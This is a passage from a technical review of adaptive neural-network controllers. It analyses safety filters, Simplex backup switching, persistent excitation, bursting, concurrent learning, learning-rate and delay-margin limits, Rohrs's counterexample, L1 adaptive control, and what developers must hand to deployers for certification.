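Kamaldar also derives a minimum margin, which shrinks exponentially with the square of the initial parameter error. The proofs of this margin and of ultimate boundedness both use the maximum of the energy function over a region around the target. That maximum is finite only if the region lies strictly inside the safe set. In the car example it does not, because a car at its desired speed of 26 m/s, 46.8 m behind the leader, is on target and exactly at the limit. The proof that the car never crosses the limit does not depend on that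 maximum.

The theorem assumes constant parameters within a known bound, unlimited commands, and a command that acts directly on the safety margin. A limit on position does not meet the last assumption, because force affects position only through speed, so the designer has to construct an extended barrier function. The simulations limited the command, so the theorem does not fully cover them. The plant equation also omits disturbances and approximation error, so if the push in the running example varies by up to 0.2, the designer has to add that amount to the filter as a fixed margin.

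Fisher and colleagues instead move the reference. Their safety buffer keeps the reference state x_m further from the limit than the plant can be from x_m:

h(x_m) ≥ |h(x) − h(x_m)|

In the running example without disturbance or leakage, the tracking error peaks at 0.43, so the reference has to dip to −0.03 or lower to keep x within 0.4. The buffer shrinks to zero as the tracking error does, and this doesn't require persistent excitation. In the simulation with the pillar, two earlier adaptive barrier designs stayed safe, but their distance from the pillar depended on how widely the designer had set the parameter ranges. The new designs passed much closer.

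Fisher and colleagues also propose a filter for plants in which the strength of the command's effect is unknown. This filter made the reference input jitter when a computer updated the command 100 times a second. They leave limits on the command for future work. Their theorems assume that the safe set is bounded, but in their simulated example it is not.

### Handing the plant to a backup controller

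Run-time assurance leaves the learning controller unchanged but limits its authority. In the usual form, the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control to a simpler, verified controller before the plant becomes unsafe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the idea to the safe testing of new controllers on critical systems, and *GURU* (2026) cites later uses in flight control and spacecraft. The learning controller needs no proof of its own here, but a UUB theorem can still be useful as evidence that the monitor will rarely have to intervene.

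In the running example, the backup can be as simple as the fixed feedback u = −20x. If the actuator can deliver at most 8 in either direction, this feedback keeps |x| ≤ 0.4 for any push up to 7.8, because it commands the full 8 when |x| reaches 0.4. Its steady error is 0.26, about five times that of the learning controller, so the deployer would use it only as a backup.

The monitor must hand over early enough to allow for a fault between checks. If it checks the plant 50 times a second, a faulty network could command +8 just after a check. With the push and the disturbance, x would then rise by 13.2 × 0.02 = 0.264 before the next check, so the monitor must hand over at x = 0.136. Normal start-up passes that threshold within 0.04 seconds, so the monitor would interrupt the network before it had learned the push. If the network is forbidden to command upwards while x is positive, the threshold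 rises to 0.296. Start-up still triggers a handover, which is necessary because the network would otherwise break the limit. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites a variant that reduces unnecessary handovers by passing limited information from the safe controller to the complex one.

In plants with momentum, the monitor also has to predict. A car at a safe distance may already be going too fast to stop. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, set out what the prediction must show. Let φ_b(τ, x) be the state that the plant reaches after τ seconds under the backup controller, starting from x. The current state is acceptable if

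h(φ_b(τ, x)) ≥ 0 for all τ from 0 to T, and h_b(φ_b(T, x)) ≥ 0.

The function h describes the safe set, and h_b describes a smaller backup set inside it. The plant must reach the backup set within T seconds without leaving the safe set. The backup controller must then keep the plant in the backup set for every parameter value in the assumed range. Unlike an ordinary barrier function, this construction ensures that a safe command exists within the actuator's limits, because the backup command is one.

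If the plant's parameters are uncertain, the prediction may be wrong. Daş and colleagues estimate the parameters online and tighten the conditions by the largest possible prediction error. This requires an estimator with a known bound on each parameter error at every moment. A typical UUB proof doesn't provide such a bound, because its bound on the weights contains W\*. Their example estimator does provide one, but it assumes that the measurements fit the parameter model with no approximation error.

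The allowance for prediction error can also grow much faster than the error itself. For a backup loop dx/dt = −x + θ, with θ uncertain by 0.1, the true prediction error never exceeds 0.1. The general formula that Daş and colleagues offer as one option gives an allowance of 0.1(e^τ − 1) after τ seconds, which is 0.17 after one second and 14.7 after five. With that formula, the backup has to reach its safe region quickly, or the monitor will reject almost every state.

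A monitor could in principle use the learning controller's Lyapunov function to decide when to switch. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that such functions are hard to find for learned controllers. The stability proof for the adaptive controllers here provides one, but it contains the unknown ideal weights. The monitor cannot compute it, so it has to rely on measured states and a model of the backup.

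Switching back to the learning controller also needs a proof. If the network keeps learning while the backup holds x at 0.26, the network's weight climbs towards 26, more than five times the ideal value. Once back in control, the network would command the actuator's full −8 and could drive the plant to the opposite limit within a quarter of a second. Freezing the weight while the backup is in control prevents this. The designer must still show that control will not keep switching between the two, for example by requiring x to fall well below the handover threshold before the network resumes control.

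## Does a bounded error mean that the network has learned the plant?

A learning controller can hold the tracking error at zero with weights that describe the plant badly. Suppose that the push in the running example is 3 + 2x instead of a constant, and that the network has two weights, Ŵ₁ for the constant part and Ŵ₂ for the part that grows with x. The deployer holds x at 1, where the push is 5 as before. The plain update laws are

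dŴ₁/dt = γe and dŴ₂/dt = γxe.

Let k = 2 and γ = 100, with no disturbance or leakage, and start at x = 1 with both weights at zero. The error goes to zero and the weights settle at 1.46 and 3.54, although the true values are 3 and 2. At x = 1 the network's output depends only on the sum of the weights, so any pair that adds up to 5 gives the right command. Both updates stop once the error is zero, so the weights never reach their true values.

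*End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (2026) compares this to a valley. The tracking error drives the weights down the steep walls, and they stop where they reach the floor. Adding leakage to the example would always bring the weights to about 2.5 each, because leakage pulls them toward zero. But as *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* points out, that does not make the observations more informative.

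The same thing happens when several robots carry one rigid object, because only their combined force and torque affect its motion. *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020) finds that even a reference rich enough for a single robot to learn its parameters can guarantee only that the average of the robots' parameter errors goes to zero.

### Persistent excitation

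The classical condition for learning the correct weights is persistent excitation. With φ as the vector of network functions, here (1, x), it requires a window length T and a level η > 0 such that

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ ηI, integrated from t to t + T, for every t ≥ t₀.

The inequality means that for every direction v of length 1 in weight space, the integral of (vᵀφ)² over the window is at least η. A window can cover every direction even though each instant gives information about only one. If x is held at 1, the integral for the direction (1, −1) is zero however long the window is. If the deployer instead switches x between 1 and −1 every ten seconds, the condition holds with T = 20 and η = 20, ignoring the brief moves between the two values.

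For networks that are linear in their weights, persistency of excitation is necessary and sufficient for the standard update laws to find the correct weights. Lekang (2023), in *Persistency of Excitation, Nonlinear Function Approximation, and Stochastic Contraction Analysis for Learning*, notes that few methods exist for achieving it. For networks whose neurons switch on at a boundary in the state space, his method is to have the plant's path cross every neuron's boundary. In his simulations, the tracking error went to zero under two different references, but the weight error did so only under the one whose path crossed all the boundaries.

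Normal operation usually limits excitation, because a furnace operator wants a constant temperature and a pilot wants level flight. Adding a small wobble may help less than expected, because the level of excitation falls with the square of the wobble's size. A sinusoidal wobble of 0.1 around x = 1, at one radian per second, gives about 1/400 as much excitation per second as alternating between 1 and −1. Jacklin notes more generally that an added excitation signal improves learning but worsens steady-state control.

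The designer also can't guarantee excitation in advance, because φ contains the plant's state, which depends on the controller and the initial errors. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (2015) therefore introduces a weaker condition in which T and η may depend on the set of initial conditions.

### Bursting

Weights that the data do not determine can drift to values that make the loop unstable. The plant then swings widely, and the swings provide the missing information. The weights recover and the swings die down until the weights drift again. Engineers call this bursting, and Anderson analysed it in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985).

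Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a very small example, a process that moves in discrete steps:

y(t + 1) = 1.5y(t) + a + u(t)

The controller's model omits the constant a. The controller uses the command u = −θ̂y + 1 to bring y to 1, adjusting only the weight θ̂. At rest, y is exactly 1 and θ̂ is 1.5 + a, because an excess in the weight can compensate for the missing constant when the output is constant. With Åström's settings for the update law, this resting state is stable only while a is below about 0.95. Above that, y begins to alternate around 1 with growing swings. A multiple of y approximates a constant poorly when y varies, so the update pulls θ̂ back towards 1.5. The swings then shrink, θ̂ rises again and the cycle repeats.

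Sensor noise can cause bursts too, because the update law feeds it into the weights. Åström studies a loop whose feedback gain fluctuates randomly in this way. If the fluctuations are strong enough, the variance of the state becomes infinite even though its average still decays to zero.

Even a small disturbance can make the controller learn the wrong weights. In the two-weight plant, suppose x wobbles by 0.1 around 1 and the disturbance equals 2(x − 1). The disturbance never exceeds the permitted 0.2, but the total push is now 1 + 4x, so the controller will learn the weights 1 and 4. If the wobble is only 0.01, a disturbance within the same limit can equal 20(x − 1), and the controller will learn −17 and 22. At x = −1 it would predict a push of −39, when the true push is 1.

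Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that arbitrarily small disturbances can produce bursts in the estimation error for a wide class of estimation algorithms. The size of the worst burst depends on how far the algorithm allows the parameters to move, and it does not shrink to zero as the disturbance does.

He also simulated the effect in a control loop with projection. Over 85 time units with a weak reference and a disturbance of at most 0.5, one controller parameter drifted from its correct value of −1 to nearly 4, the edge of the permitted region. Then the disturbance stopped and the reference rose to 1 for 15 time units. With the parameter at 4, any deviation of this plant grows about 55-fold per time unit until the update law reacts. The bursts recurred in every cycle.

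Tsakalis tested two remedies on the same plant. A dead zone made the bursts much smaller, but the error came close to 2 in the periods when the reference was only 1. The other remedy shrinks the projection region during operation by ruling out parameter values inconsistent with the measurements. After an initial transient like that of ordinary projection, it kept bursts small and let the error go to zero whenever the disturbance was absent. This remedy requires more computation, and the designer must know a bound on the disturbance at every instant, including start-up effects. The guarantee covers only plants that do not change.

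Bursting can still occur with leakage, because in calm periods leakage can pull a weight away from the value that keeps the plant stable. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (2025) cites a paper on bursting in continuous-time systems with leakage.

Under the plain law, the excitation must be large compared with the disturbance to keep the weights bounded. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives a threshold that Narendra and Annaswamy derived in 1986. For the one-weight plant dx/dt = w\*x + u + d, the threshold is D/k, or 0.1. The weight stays bounded with a constant reference above 0.1, but it can grow without limit if the reference is held at 0.05 and the disturbance stays at −0.2.

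### Concurrent learning

Concurrent learning stores past measurements and keeps learning from them after the plant has gone quiet. For each stored point j the controller records φ_j and the push y_j = dx/dt − u that it measured there. It then adds the stored prediction errors to the update law:

dŴ/dt = γφe + γ_c Σ φ_j(y_j − φ_jᵀŴ)

If the measurements are exact, the extra term contributes −(γ_c/γ)W̃ᵀGW̃ to dV/dt, where G = Σ φ_jφ_jᵀ. When G has full rank, this is negative for every non-zero weight error. A rank condition on recorded data, which the controller can check as it runs, therefore replaces a condition on all future data. Emami and colleagues consider the method's main benefit to be that it needs neither persistent excitation nor a high learning rate.

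Two stored points are enough for the two-weight plant, one at x = 1 and one at x = −1. G is then twice the identity matrix. With γ_c = 1 and no disturbance, V falls as e^(−4t), and if the tracking error starts at zero, the weight error shrinks to a tenth of its initial size within 1.2 seconds. The plant can stay at x = 1 during this time, but it must have visited x = −1 earlier because the method can only use information that the plant has already produced.

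The quality of the stored points matters as well as their rank. If each point contains a disturbance of up to 0.2, each weight calculated from them is wrong by at most 0.2. If the two points are at x = 1 and x = 1.1 instead, G still has full rank, but the second weight can be wrong by as much as 4. A certifier should therefore ask for the smallest eigenvalue of G, which is 2 in the first case and about 0.002 in the second.

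*System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (Hart, Patil and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to all layers of a deep network. The extension replaces φ_j with the network's Jacobian at each stored point and recalculates the Jacobian as the weights change. An estimator supplies dx/dt, which sensors rarely measure directly, and the controller stores no data until the estimator has settled.

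They compared two versions with a baseline that had no stored data, on two simulated plants and two trajectories. For the first plant on a circular path, the results were:

| Controller | Tracking error (rad) | Model error on the path (N) | Model error at 100 random points (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored data | 0.0146 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Concurrent learning, first version | 0.0144 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
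| Concurrent learning, second version | 0.0144 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Across all the simulations, stored data cut the model error by 40.5% to 73.6% on the path and by 58.9% to 74.8% away from it. The tracking error hardly changed because the fixed feedback is so strong. With the published gains, a steady model error of 1.56 N would shift a joint by only about 0.003 rad. For the second plant, the baseline network's error at the random points was 1.44 N, which is worse than the error of about 0.87 N from a network that always output zero. Even so, the baseline's tracking error was within 2% of the others.

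The results are weaker evidence about long-term memory, because the stack held only the last two seconds of data, a quarter of a lap on the circular path. The theorem also requires the stored data to stay rich enough from some point on, but Hart and colleagues report only that the data in the circular runs were rich enough at least once. On the other path, one version's data were never rich enough, yet it still improved on the baseline.

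The theorem establishes ultimate boundedness but not uniform ultimate boundedness, because the stored data depend on the plant's initial state, and so the ultimate bound does too.

### Different weights, same function

Even perfect data cannot uniquely determine the weights of a deep network, because different sets of weights can compute the same function. If two weights in series must have a product of 5, for example, the pairs (1, 5) and (0.1, 50) are equivalent, and Hart and colleagues use a network of this kind to show that there can be infinitely many equivalent sets. No experiment can distinguish them, so the rank condition fails at every point, however the plant moves.

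Hart and colleagues respond by limiting the search to a chosen region and penalising large weights. Their condition for a unique answer across the whole region can't hold for a network with hidden layers, because the region includes the point where all weights are zero, and a small change to an inner weight there doesn't affect the output. They also give a local version that needs to hold only at one set of ideal weights. This is more realistic for the smooth neurons they use, because the different sets of weights that give the same output can be isolated from one another.

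Different sets of weights can be equivalent, so anyone checking whether, for example, two identical aircraft have learned the same thing should compare the networks' outputs over the relevant states rather than their weights.

### Does a certifier need to verify convergence?

Jacklin says the crux of an acceptable certification plan is verifying that the learning algorithm converges to the correct values, stably and fast enough, because learning is all that separates an adaptive controller from a conventional one. This is hard, he explains, because a neuron with six inputs needs at least six independent measurements, and two accelerometers on the same wing may give nearly the same measurement. Also, the signals become so small near the optimum that the algorithm may start fitting sensor noise, and the weights can diverge.

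Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, found that no formal method could verify convergence to the correct solution within a given time. He warned that "incorrect learning is worse than no learning at all."

Suppose the deployer of the two-weight plant stores the weights 1.46 and 3.54 and later restarts the plant at x = −1. The true push there is 1, but the network predicts −2.07, an error of 3.07. Restarting with zero weights would have given an error of only 1. The Lyapunov function does not reveal this, because it measures distance in weight space and is lower for the stored weights than for zero weights.

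Other uses of the weights run into the same problem:

- **New manoeuvres:** if the deployer freezes the weights at x = 1 and then moves the reference to −1, the error settles at 0.87.
- **Diagnosis:** a monitor that reads Ŵ₁ as the plant's constant heat load will report less than half the true value.
- **Handover:** a backup controller that uses the learned model to predict the plant's motion at x = −1 will get even the direction of the push wrong.

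The opposing view is that the purpose of control is to keep the error small. *Accelerating Adaptive Systems via Normalized Parameter Estimation Laws* (2025) calls parameter convergence desirable but secondary. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* goes further and argues that a controller can guarantee safe behaviour before it has finished learning. Nobody can guarantee persistent excitation in a closed loop, so parameter convergence can't be guaranteed either. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) supports this view with a theorem for plants without disturbances. The state and the excited part of the weight error converge exponentially, while the unexcited part stays unchanged and has not yet affected control.

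This reply is correct as far as the UUB theorem goes. With leakage at σ = 0.01 and a disturbance of up to 0.2, the two-weight controller has an ultimate bound of 0.39, whether or not its weights are right. Its steady error at x = 1 without a disturbance is only 0.02, but a certifier can't use months of such readings to justify a tighter bound, because the plant's operation never tested the other direction in weight space. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* attributes bursting to incomplete learning combined with disturbances.

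Requiring the weights themselves to converge would be too strict, and meaningless for many deep networks. Jacklin accepts that the correct weights may be unknowable, and suggests testing the learning algorithm separately on artificial aircraft models with a known, unique solution. Such tests can expose a faulty algorithm, but they can't show what the network has learned in a particular plant. To assess that, the certifier can check how accurate the network's predictions are over the states where someone will rely on them. A deployer who plans to reuse the weights should also store the range of states over which they were learned.

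## What happens when the deployer chooses the learning rate?

The proof of ultimate boundedness holds for every positive learning rate γ. A deployer who retunes γ on site therefore breaks no condition of the theorem, and a larger γ often gives a smaller proven bound. But a real loop has delays in its sensors, computer and actuators, and the theorem assumes there are none. The delay margin is the longest extra delay that a loop tolerates before it becomes unstable. In the running example with the constant push of 5, it shrinks as γ grows:

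| γ | Proven bound on the error | Actual peak without delay | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 0.65 s |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.18 s |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.029 s |
| 1000 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.012 s |

All four rows use k = 2 and σ = 0.01, start with x and Ŵ at zero, and hold the disturbance at 0.2. At γ = 1 the error peaks at 1.9 and then settles at about 0.05, as it does at the other three rates. The proven bound at γ = 1 is twice 2.6, the most the error can settle at with learning switched off, so someone judging by the theorem alone would conclude that learning at this rate makes control worse.

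The bound stops improving at γ = 200, where σγ equals k. A designer can lower it further by reducing σ as well. With γ = 1000 and σ = 0.002 the bound is 0.19, but the delay margin falls to 0.004 s.

### Where the delay margin comes from

This example is linear, so standard methods give its delay margin exactly. Let s stand for differentiation with respect to time. The update law then reads Ŵ = γx/(s + γσ), the fixed feedback adds kx, and the plant integrates the sum. The gain around the loop is

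L(s) = (1/s)[k + γ/(s + γσ)].

A delay of τ seconds doesn't change the size of an oscillation, but it shifts an oscillation of frequency ω back by ωτ radians. The loop is on the edge of instability when an oscillation comes back with the same size and exactly the timing that sustains it. With s = jω, the condition |L| = 1 gives the frequency at which this can happen:

ω⁴ + (γ²σ² − k²)ω² − γ²(1 + kσ)² = 0

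At that frequency, the loop can lose this much more phase before the oscillation sustains itself:

θ = arctan[kω/(γ(1 + kσ))] + arctan(γσ/ω)

The delay margin is θ/ω. For γ = 100, ω is 10.2 radians per second and θ is 0.295 radians, so the margin is 0.029 s.

When both angles are small, ω is close to √γ and the result simplifies to

delay margin ≈ k/γ + σ.

At γ = 1000, leakage supplies 0.010 s of the 0.012 s delay margin. It also causes a steady error of about σW\*, so each extra millisecond of margin gained through leakage adds about 0.005 to the error. An actuator lag has much the same effect as a delay. At γ = 100, a lag of 0.05 s makes the loop unstable, while the theoretical bound remains 0.52.

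For most networks, the margin also depends on the plant's operating point, because γ acts through the network functions φ. In the plant with the unknown growth term w\*x, φ is x itself, so near a constant reference r the learning loop has an effective rate of γr². With γ unchanged, tripling the reference raises the effective rate ninefold, and switching the sensor from metres to millimetres raises it a millionfold.

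Jacklin notes that conventional gain and phase margins don't apply to an adaptive system as a whole, although engineers can calculate them in simulation, one operating point at a time. Nguyen lists loss of robustness at large adaptive gain as a basic problem and says that standard Lyapunov theory cannot predict how close a system is to instability.

According to Jacklin, formulas for choosing the gain exist, but high gains often make the tracking error oscillate, especially when the sensors are noisy. Engineers usually find a compromise gain by trial and error in high-fidelity simulation. He objects to this method as a basis for certification because it gives testers no predefined values and is hard to repeat on the real aircraft.

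### A computer that works in steps

The theorem treats learning as continuous, but a computer measures, calculates and then holds its command until the next step. With a step of h seconds, the example becomes

x(n+1) = x(n) + h[5 − kx(n) − Ŵ(n) + d]

Ŵ(n+1) = Ŵ(n) + hγ[x(n) − σŴ(n)].

The equation for x is exact if d is constant within a step, because this plant simply integrates whatever command the computer holds. Oscillations die out only if

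γ[h(1 + kσ) − σ] < k.

With h = 0.02 s, the limit on γ is about 190. At γ = 100 the loop is stable, but oscillations take three times as long to die out as the continuous-time theory predicts. At γ = 1000 the oscillations grow almost fiftyfold every second, even though the proven bound there is the smallest in the table.

If the program updates the weight from the newest measurement before it calculates the command, rather than after, the limit rises from about 190 to about 4,900. Both orders faithfully implement the published law.

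The learning rate γ is limited because the cancellation in the proof is not exact in discrete time. Each weight step adds h²γφ²x²/2 to V, a term that disappears in continuous time. This term grows with γ, and the fixed feedback has to reduce V by more than the term adds. Lewis and colleagues say quadratic terms like this make adaptive control harder in discrete time than in continuous time.

They present limits that Jagannathan and Lewis derived in the 1990s for plants described in steps. With r as the tracking error, the closed loop is

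r(n+1) = k_v r(n) + W̃ᵀφ + ε + d,

where k_v is the fraction of the error that fixed feedback leaves after one step. The weights change by aφr(n+1), where a is the learning rate per step. If φ is persistently exciting, both errors are UUB provided that

a‖φ‖² < 1 and k_v² < 1 − a‖φ‖².

Each update multiplies the weight error in the direction of φ by 1 − a‖φ‖², so the condition on the learning rate a prevents the update from overshooting. Under the condition on k_v, faster learning requires feedback that removes more of the error at each step.

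In the running example, a is h²γ and k_v is 0.96, so the theorem allows γ up to 196. Without leakage, and with the newest measurement in the update as the theorem requires, the loop is stable for γ up to about 9,800. The theorem's limit is therefore safe here, but too strict by a factor of 50.

The limit also depends on the size of the network. The output of a sigmoid neuron is at most 1, so ‖φ‖² can be as large as the number of neurons N, and in the worst case a must stay below 1/N. Lewis and colleagues note that practitioners had often found that large networks need slow learning, but had no adequate explanation. They simulated a two-joint arm with 25 neurons, for which the worst-case limit is 0.04. The arm tracked well at a = 0.1, presumably because most neurons were well below their maximum output. When they raised the rate to 0.51, the weights grew without bound.

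Their remedy is to divide the rate by the current size of φ:

a = ξ/(ζ + ‖φ‖²), with 0 < ξ < 1 and ζ > 0

They call this a projection algorithm, though it doesn't confine the weights to a region. It satisfies the condition on *a* for any network size, but not necessarily the one on k_v. With ξ = 0.5, fixed feedback may have to remove about 30% of the error at every step, but in the running example it removes only 4%. Lewis and colleagues also leave the approximation domain out of these proofs. They acknowledge that it is technically necessary, but say that including it would make the already complicated proofs harder to follow.

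### Rohrs's counterexample

Slow learning and fast sampling don't remove the danger if the plant contains dynamics that the designer left out. The best-known demonstration is by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The designer's model of the plant is 2/(s + 1). The true plant is

[2/(s + 1)] × [229/(s² + 30s + 229)].

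The extra factor responds about 15 times as fast as the modelled part and passes slow signals unchanged. The controller applies u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is now the operator's command and y is the measured output. It is designed to make the plant respond like a faster first-order system. Both gains follow the plain update law, with a learning rate of 1 and no leakage. Their starting values, k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, would be safe if held fixed. With k_y fixed, the true plant remains stable for values down to about −17.

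| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle while k_y drifts, then instability |
| 0 | 3, constant | Output settles for a long time, then instability |

The update law multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product. If the error and the signal contain sine waves of the same frequency, with amplitudes A and C and a phase difference of θ, the product of those waves averages ½AC cos θ. Unless that average is zero, the integral grows for as long as the sine waves last.

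This leads to instability in two ways. At 16.1 radians per second, the controlled plant's response lags by 180°, so a correction meant to oppose the oscillation reinforces it. The oscillation grows until the loop becomes unstable, even while the gains are at values that would be safe if fixed. At other frequencies, the oscillation stays moderate, but the disturbance keeps pushing k_y in one direction until it leaves the stable range.

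A small disturbance only delays instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so a disturbance one tenth the size takes a hundred times as long. A lower learning rate also slows the drift in k_y. In a plant whose unmodelled part was less well damped, a disturbance of 0.1 caused instability in about the same time as 0.5 had before, because k_y did not have to drift as far.

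They concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods unless someone fixed this sensitivity. In 1985 they softened their position and accepted such algorithms where a known stable backup controller or another safety net is available.

The stability theorems assume that the designer knows the plant's relative degree (the number of poles minus the number of zeros). The unmodelled factor raises it from one to three, so the example doesn't contradict the theorems. Rohrs and colleagues argue that every physical plant has unmodelled dynamics at high enough frequencies, so the assumption never quite holds. That objection applies equally to the UUB proof, which assumes that the plant has no dynamics beyond those in the model.

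Most fixes change the update law. Leakage stops it from integrating indefinitely, but in Ioannou and Kokotovic's simulations, leakage kept a plant with an unmodelled lag stable only at suitable settings. Engineers can also monitor whether the signals are rich enough to learn from, and switch learning off when they are not.

In separate work on linear plants, Nguyen analyses a modified update law called the optimal control modification and applies it to Rohrs's example. As the learning rate tends to infinity, the closed loop approaches a linear system, which engineers can analyse with ordinary methods. The running example behaves similarly if σ stays at 0.01. The weight then follows x/σ almost instantly, and the controller becomes fixed feedback with a gain of 102. The delay margin therefore falls to a minimum of about 0.011 s when γ is in the thousands, then rises towards 0.015 s instead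 of shrinking to zero.

*Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* instead applies retrospective cost adaptive control, which works on sampled measurements, to the plant with its unmodelled dynamics. The controller stabilises the plant and eventually follows the sinusoidal command.

### L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control is an attempt to make fast learning safe by design. Cao and Hovakimyan (2007), in *Novel L1 Neural Network Adaptive Control Architecture With Guaranteed Transient Performance*, observe that a high learning rate in a conventional scheme makes the command oscillate at high frequency. They let the estimate change fast, but a low-pass filter removes its quick variations before it reaches the plant.

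The plant then stays close to an idealised reference system, in which the filter acts on the true uncertainty instead of an estimate. The theorem bounds the difference between the two systems, in both state and command, from the first moment. A higher learning rate reduces this bound until only the network's approximation error matters. Without the filter, the bound on the command becomes infinite.

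In the running example, the controller runs a predictor x̂ alongside the plant and learns from the prediction error:

dx̂/dt = −kx̂ + Ŵ + u_f

dŴ/dt = −γ(x̂ − x)

The command is u = −kx + u_f, where u_f is −Ŵ after a filter c/(s + c). When γ is very large, Ŵ follows the push almost instantly, and the command becomes

u = −(k + c)x − kc∫x dt.

With c = 10, the filtered design has a delay margin of 0.12 s and a peak error of 0.35. Both are better than the original controller's values at γ = 100, which were 0.029 s and 0.46.

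However, the last formula contains neither γ nor Ŵ. It describes a proportional-integral controller with fixed gains of 12 and 20, the kind used in most industrial processes. Critics of L1 control argue that with fast adaptation it is effectively a fixed linear controller whose robustness comes from the filter. The running example especially favors their argument because integral feedback is the standard way to counter a constant push.

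The compromise between performance and delay also remains, but the designer now makes it through c. Raising c to 100 reduces the error further and cuts the delay margin to 0.015 s. Nor can the designer make the filter as slow as the delay might require. Cao and Hovakimyan require that

‖G‖₁ × (steepest slope of the unknown function) < 1,

where G depends on the feedback and the filter, and ‖G‖₁ is the most by which it can amplify a bounded signal. With c = 10, this allows a slope of up to about 7.5. The hidden push in the earlier example, with its slope of 20, would need a c of about 34, and the delay margin would fall to 0.042 s.

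Fast learning also requires a fast computer. If the computer updates the predictor and the weight in simple steps of 20 ms, the estimator is stable only for γ below 100. The guarantee is also local, and the designer must know a region that contains the ideal weights. However, an L1 controller stayed stable when researchers flew it on a small unmanned aircraft with artificially added unmodelled dynamics.

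### What recent theorems require of the rate

Most continuous-time proofs don't restrict the learning rate, as with γ in the running example. Two recent theorems treat it differently, but the deployer can't get a usable number from either.

*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) presents an actor-critic controller for an air vehicle's angle of attack. It proves that the weight errors are uniformly ultimately bounded if the learning rates stay below certain caps. Each cap is the minimum, over all time steps, of an expression that contains the networks' inputs, outputs and weights. The deployer can therefore calculate the caps only after a run, and changing the learning rate would change the run and could change the caps.

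The critic's learning rate is an exception, because the most important term in its cap has a known limit. The critic has seven hidden neurons with outputs between −1 and 1, so if its weights and inputs stay bounded, any rate below 1/7, or about 0.14, satisfies the cap. The simulations used 0.1, which this check would no longer cover if the critic had ten or more hidden neurons.

The actor's learning rates were far smaller, at 1.5 and 0.85 millionths. The cap on these rates depends on the critic's weights and on an online estimate of how strongly the command affects the vehicle. The printed theorem omits a factor of one half that appears in its proof, so one of its caps is twice as high as the proof supports. Li and van Kampen acknowledge that the caps are hard to verify numerically for their controller.

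Another cap on the learning rate falls as the penalty on abrupt commands rises. The theorem treats this penalty as constant, but the simulated controller raised it during roughly the first 15 seconds, so a rate that satisfied the cap at the start might not satisfy it later. The penalty has its own update rate, for which Li and van Kampen tried 0.0044, 0.00448 and 0.0045. The lowest value produced noisy, switching commands and the other two produced smooth ones, so rounding the rate to two significant figures could be enough to change the controller's behavior.

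The greenhouse theorem in *VPD-Centric Cascading Control with Neural Network Optimization for Energy-Efficient Climate Management* leads to the opposite choice of learning rate from the running example. Its ultimate bound grows with the learning rate, so by the theorem alone the best rate is zero. The paper's field data suggest that some learning is better than none. The controlled variable had a standard deviation of 0.10 kPa at facilities with fixed gains and 0.06 kPa at those with the network, although the data are proprietary and the network also chose the temperature and humidity targets.

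### What the developer has to hand over

The deployer needs a range of learning rates that holds for the installed loop. In the running example, suppose the network is accurate only for |x| ≤ 1. The proof that the plant stays there, starting from x = 0, requires γ above 27. The upper limit depends on the hardware. For a computer that updates 50 times a second and calculates each weight from the previous measurement, it is:

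| Extra delay in the loop | Highest stable γ |
|---|---|
| None | 192 |
| 20 ms | 64 |
| 40 ms | 38 |
| 60 ms | 27 |

With 60 ms of extra delay, no learning rate satisfies both requirements. The lower limit of 27 is based on the true push of 5, which the developer may not know. If the developer knows only that the push is at most 8, the lower limit rises to 66, and a single extra step of delay is enough to rule out every rate. The developer then has to change the design, for example by sampling faster or starting the weight closer to its expected value.

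These upper limits mark the edge of instability, so an approved range should stop well below them. Nguyen reports that NASA drew up initial metrics for adaptive control in 2009, including stability margin, transient performance and steady-state error, which still needed validation in simulation and flight. A developer could state the range in those terms. For the guarantee to survive tuning, developer and deployer need to divide the work roughly as follows:

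| Subject | Developer supplies | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Lower and upper limits, with the proven bound and delay margin at each end | Tunes only within the limits |
| Timing | Sampling period, order of calculations and longest permitted delay | Measures the delay of the installed loop, including actuator lag |
| Other settings | Locked values for feedback gain, leakage, starting weights, weight limits, network size and signal scaling | Leaves them unchanged |
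| Operating conditions | Limits on the reference and on ‖φ‖ | Logs γ‖φ‖² and stops learning if it exceeds its limit |
| Changes | A list of changes that make the range invalid | Has the range verified again before restarting |

The list of changes has to include some that look harmless. A new sensor filter that adds 20 ms of delay cuts the highest stable γ from 192 to 64, so a plant that ran well at γ = 100 would become unstable. A software update that reorders the calculations or adds neurons can also change the limits.

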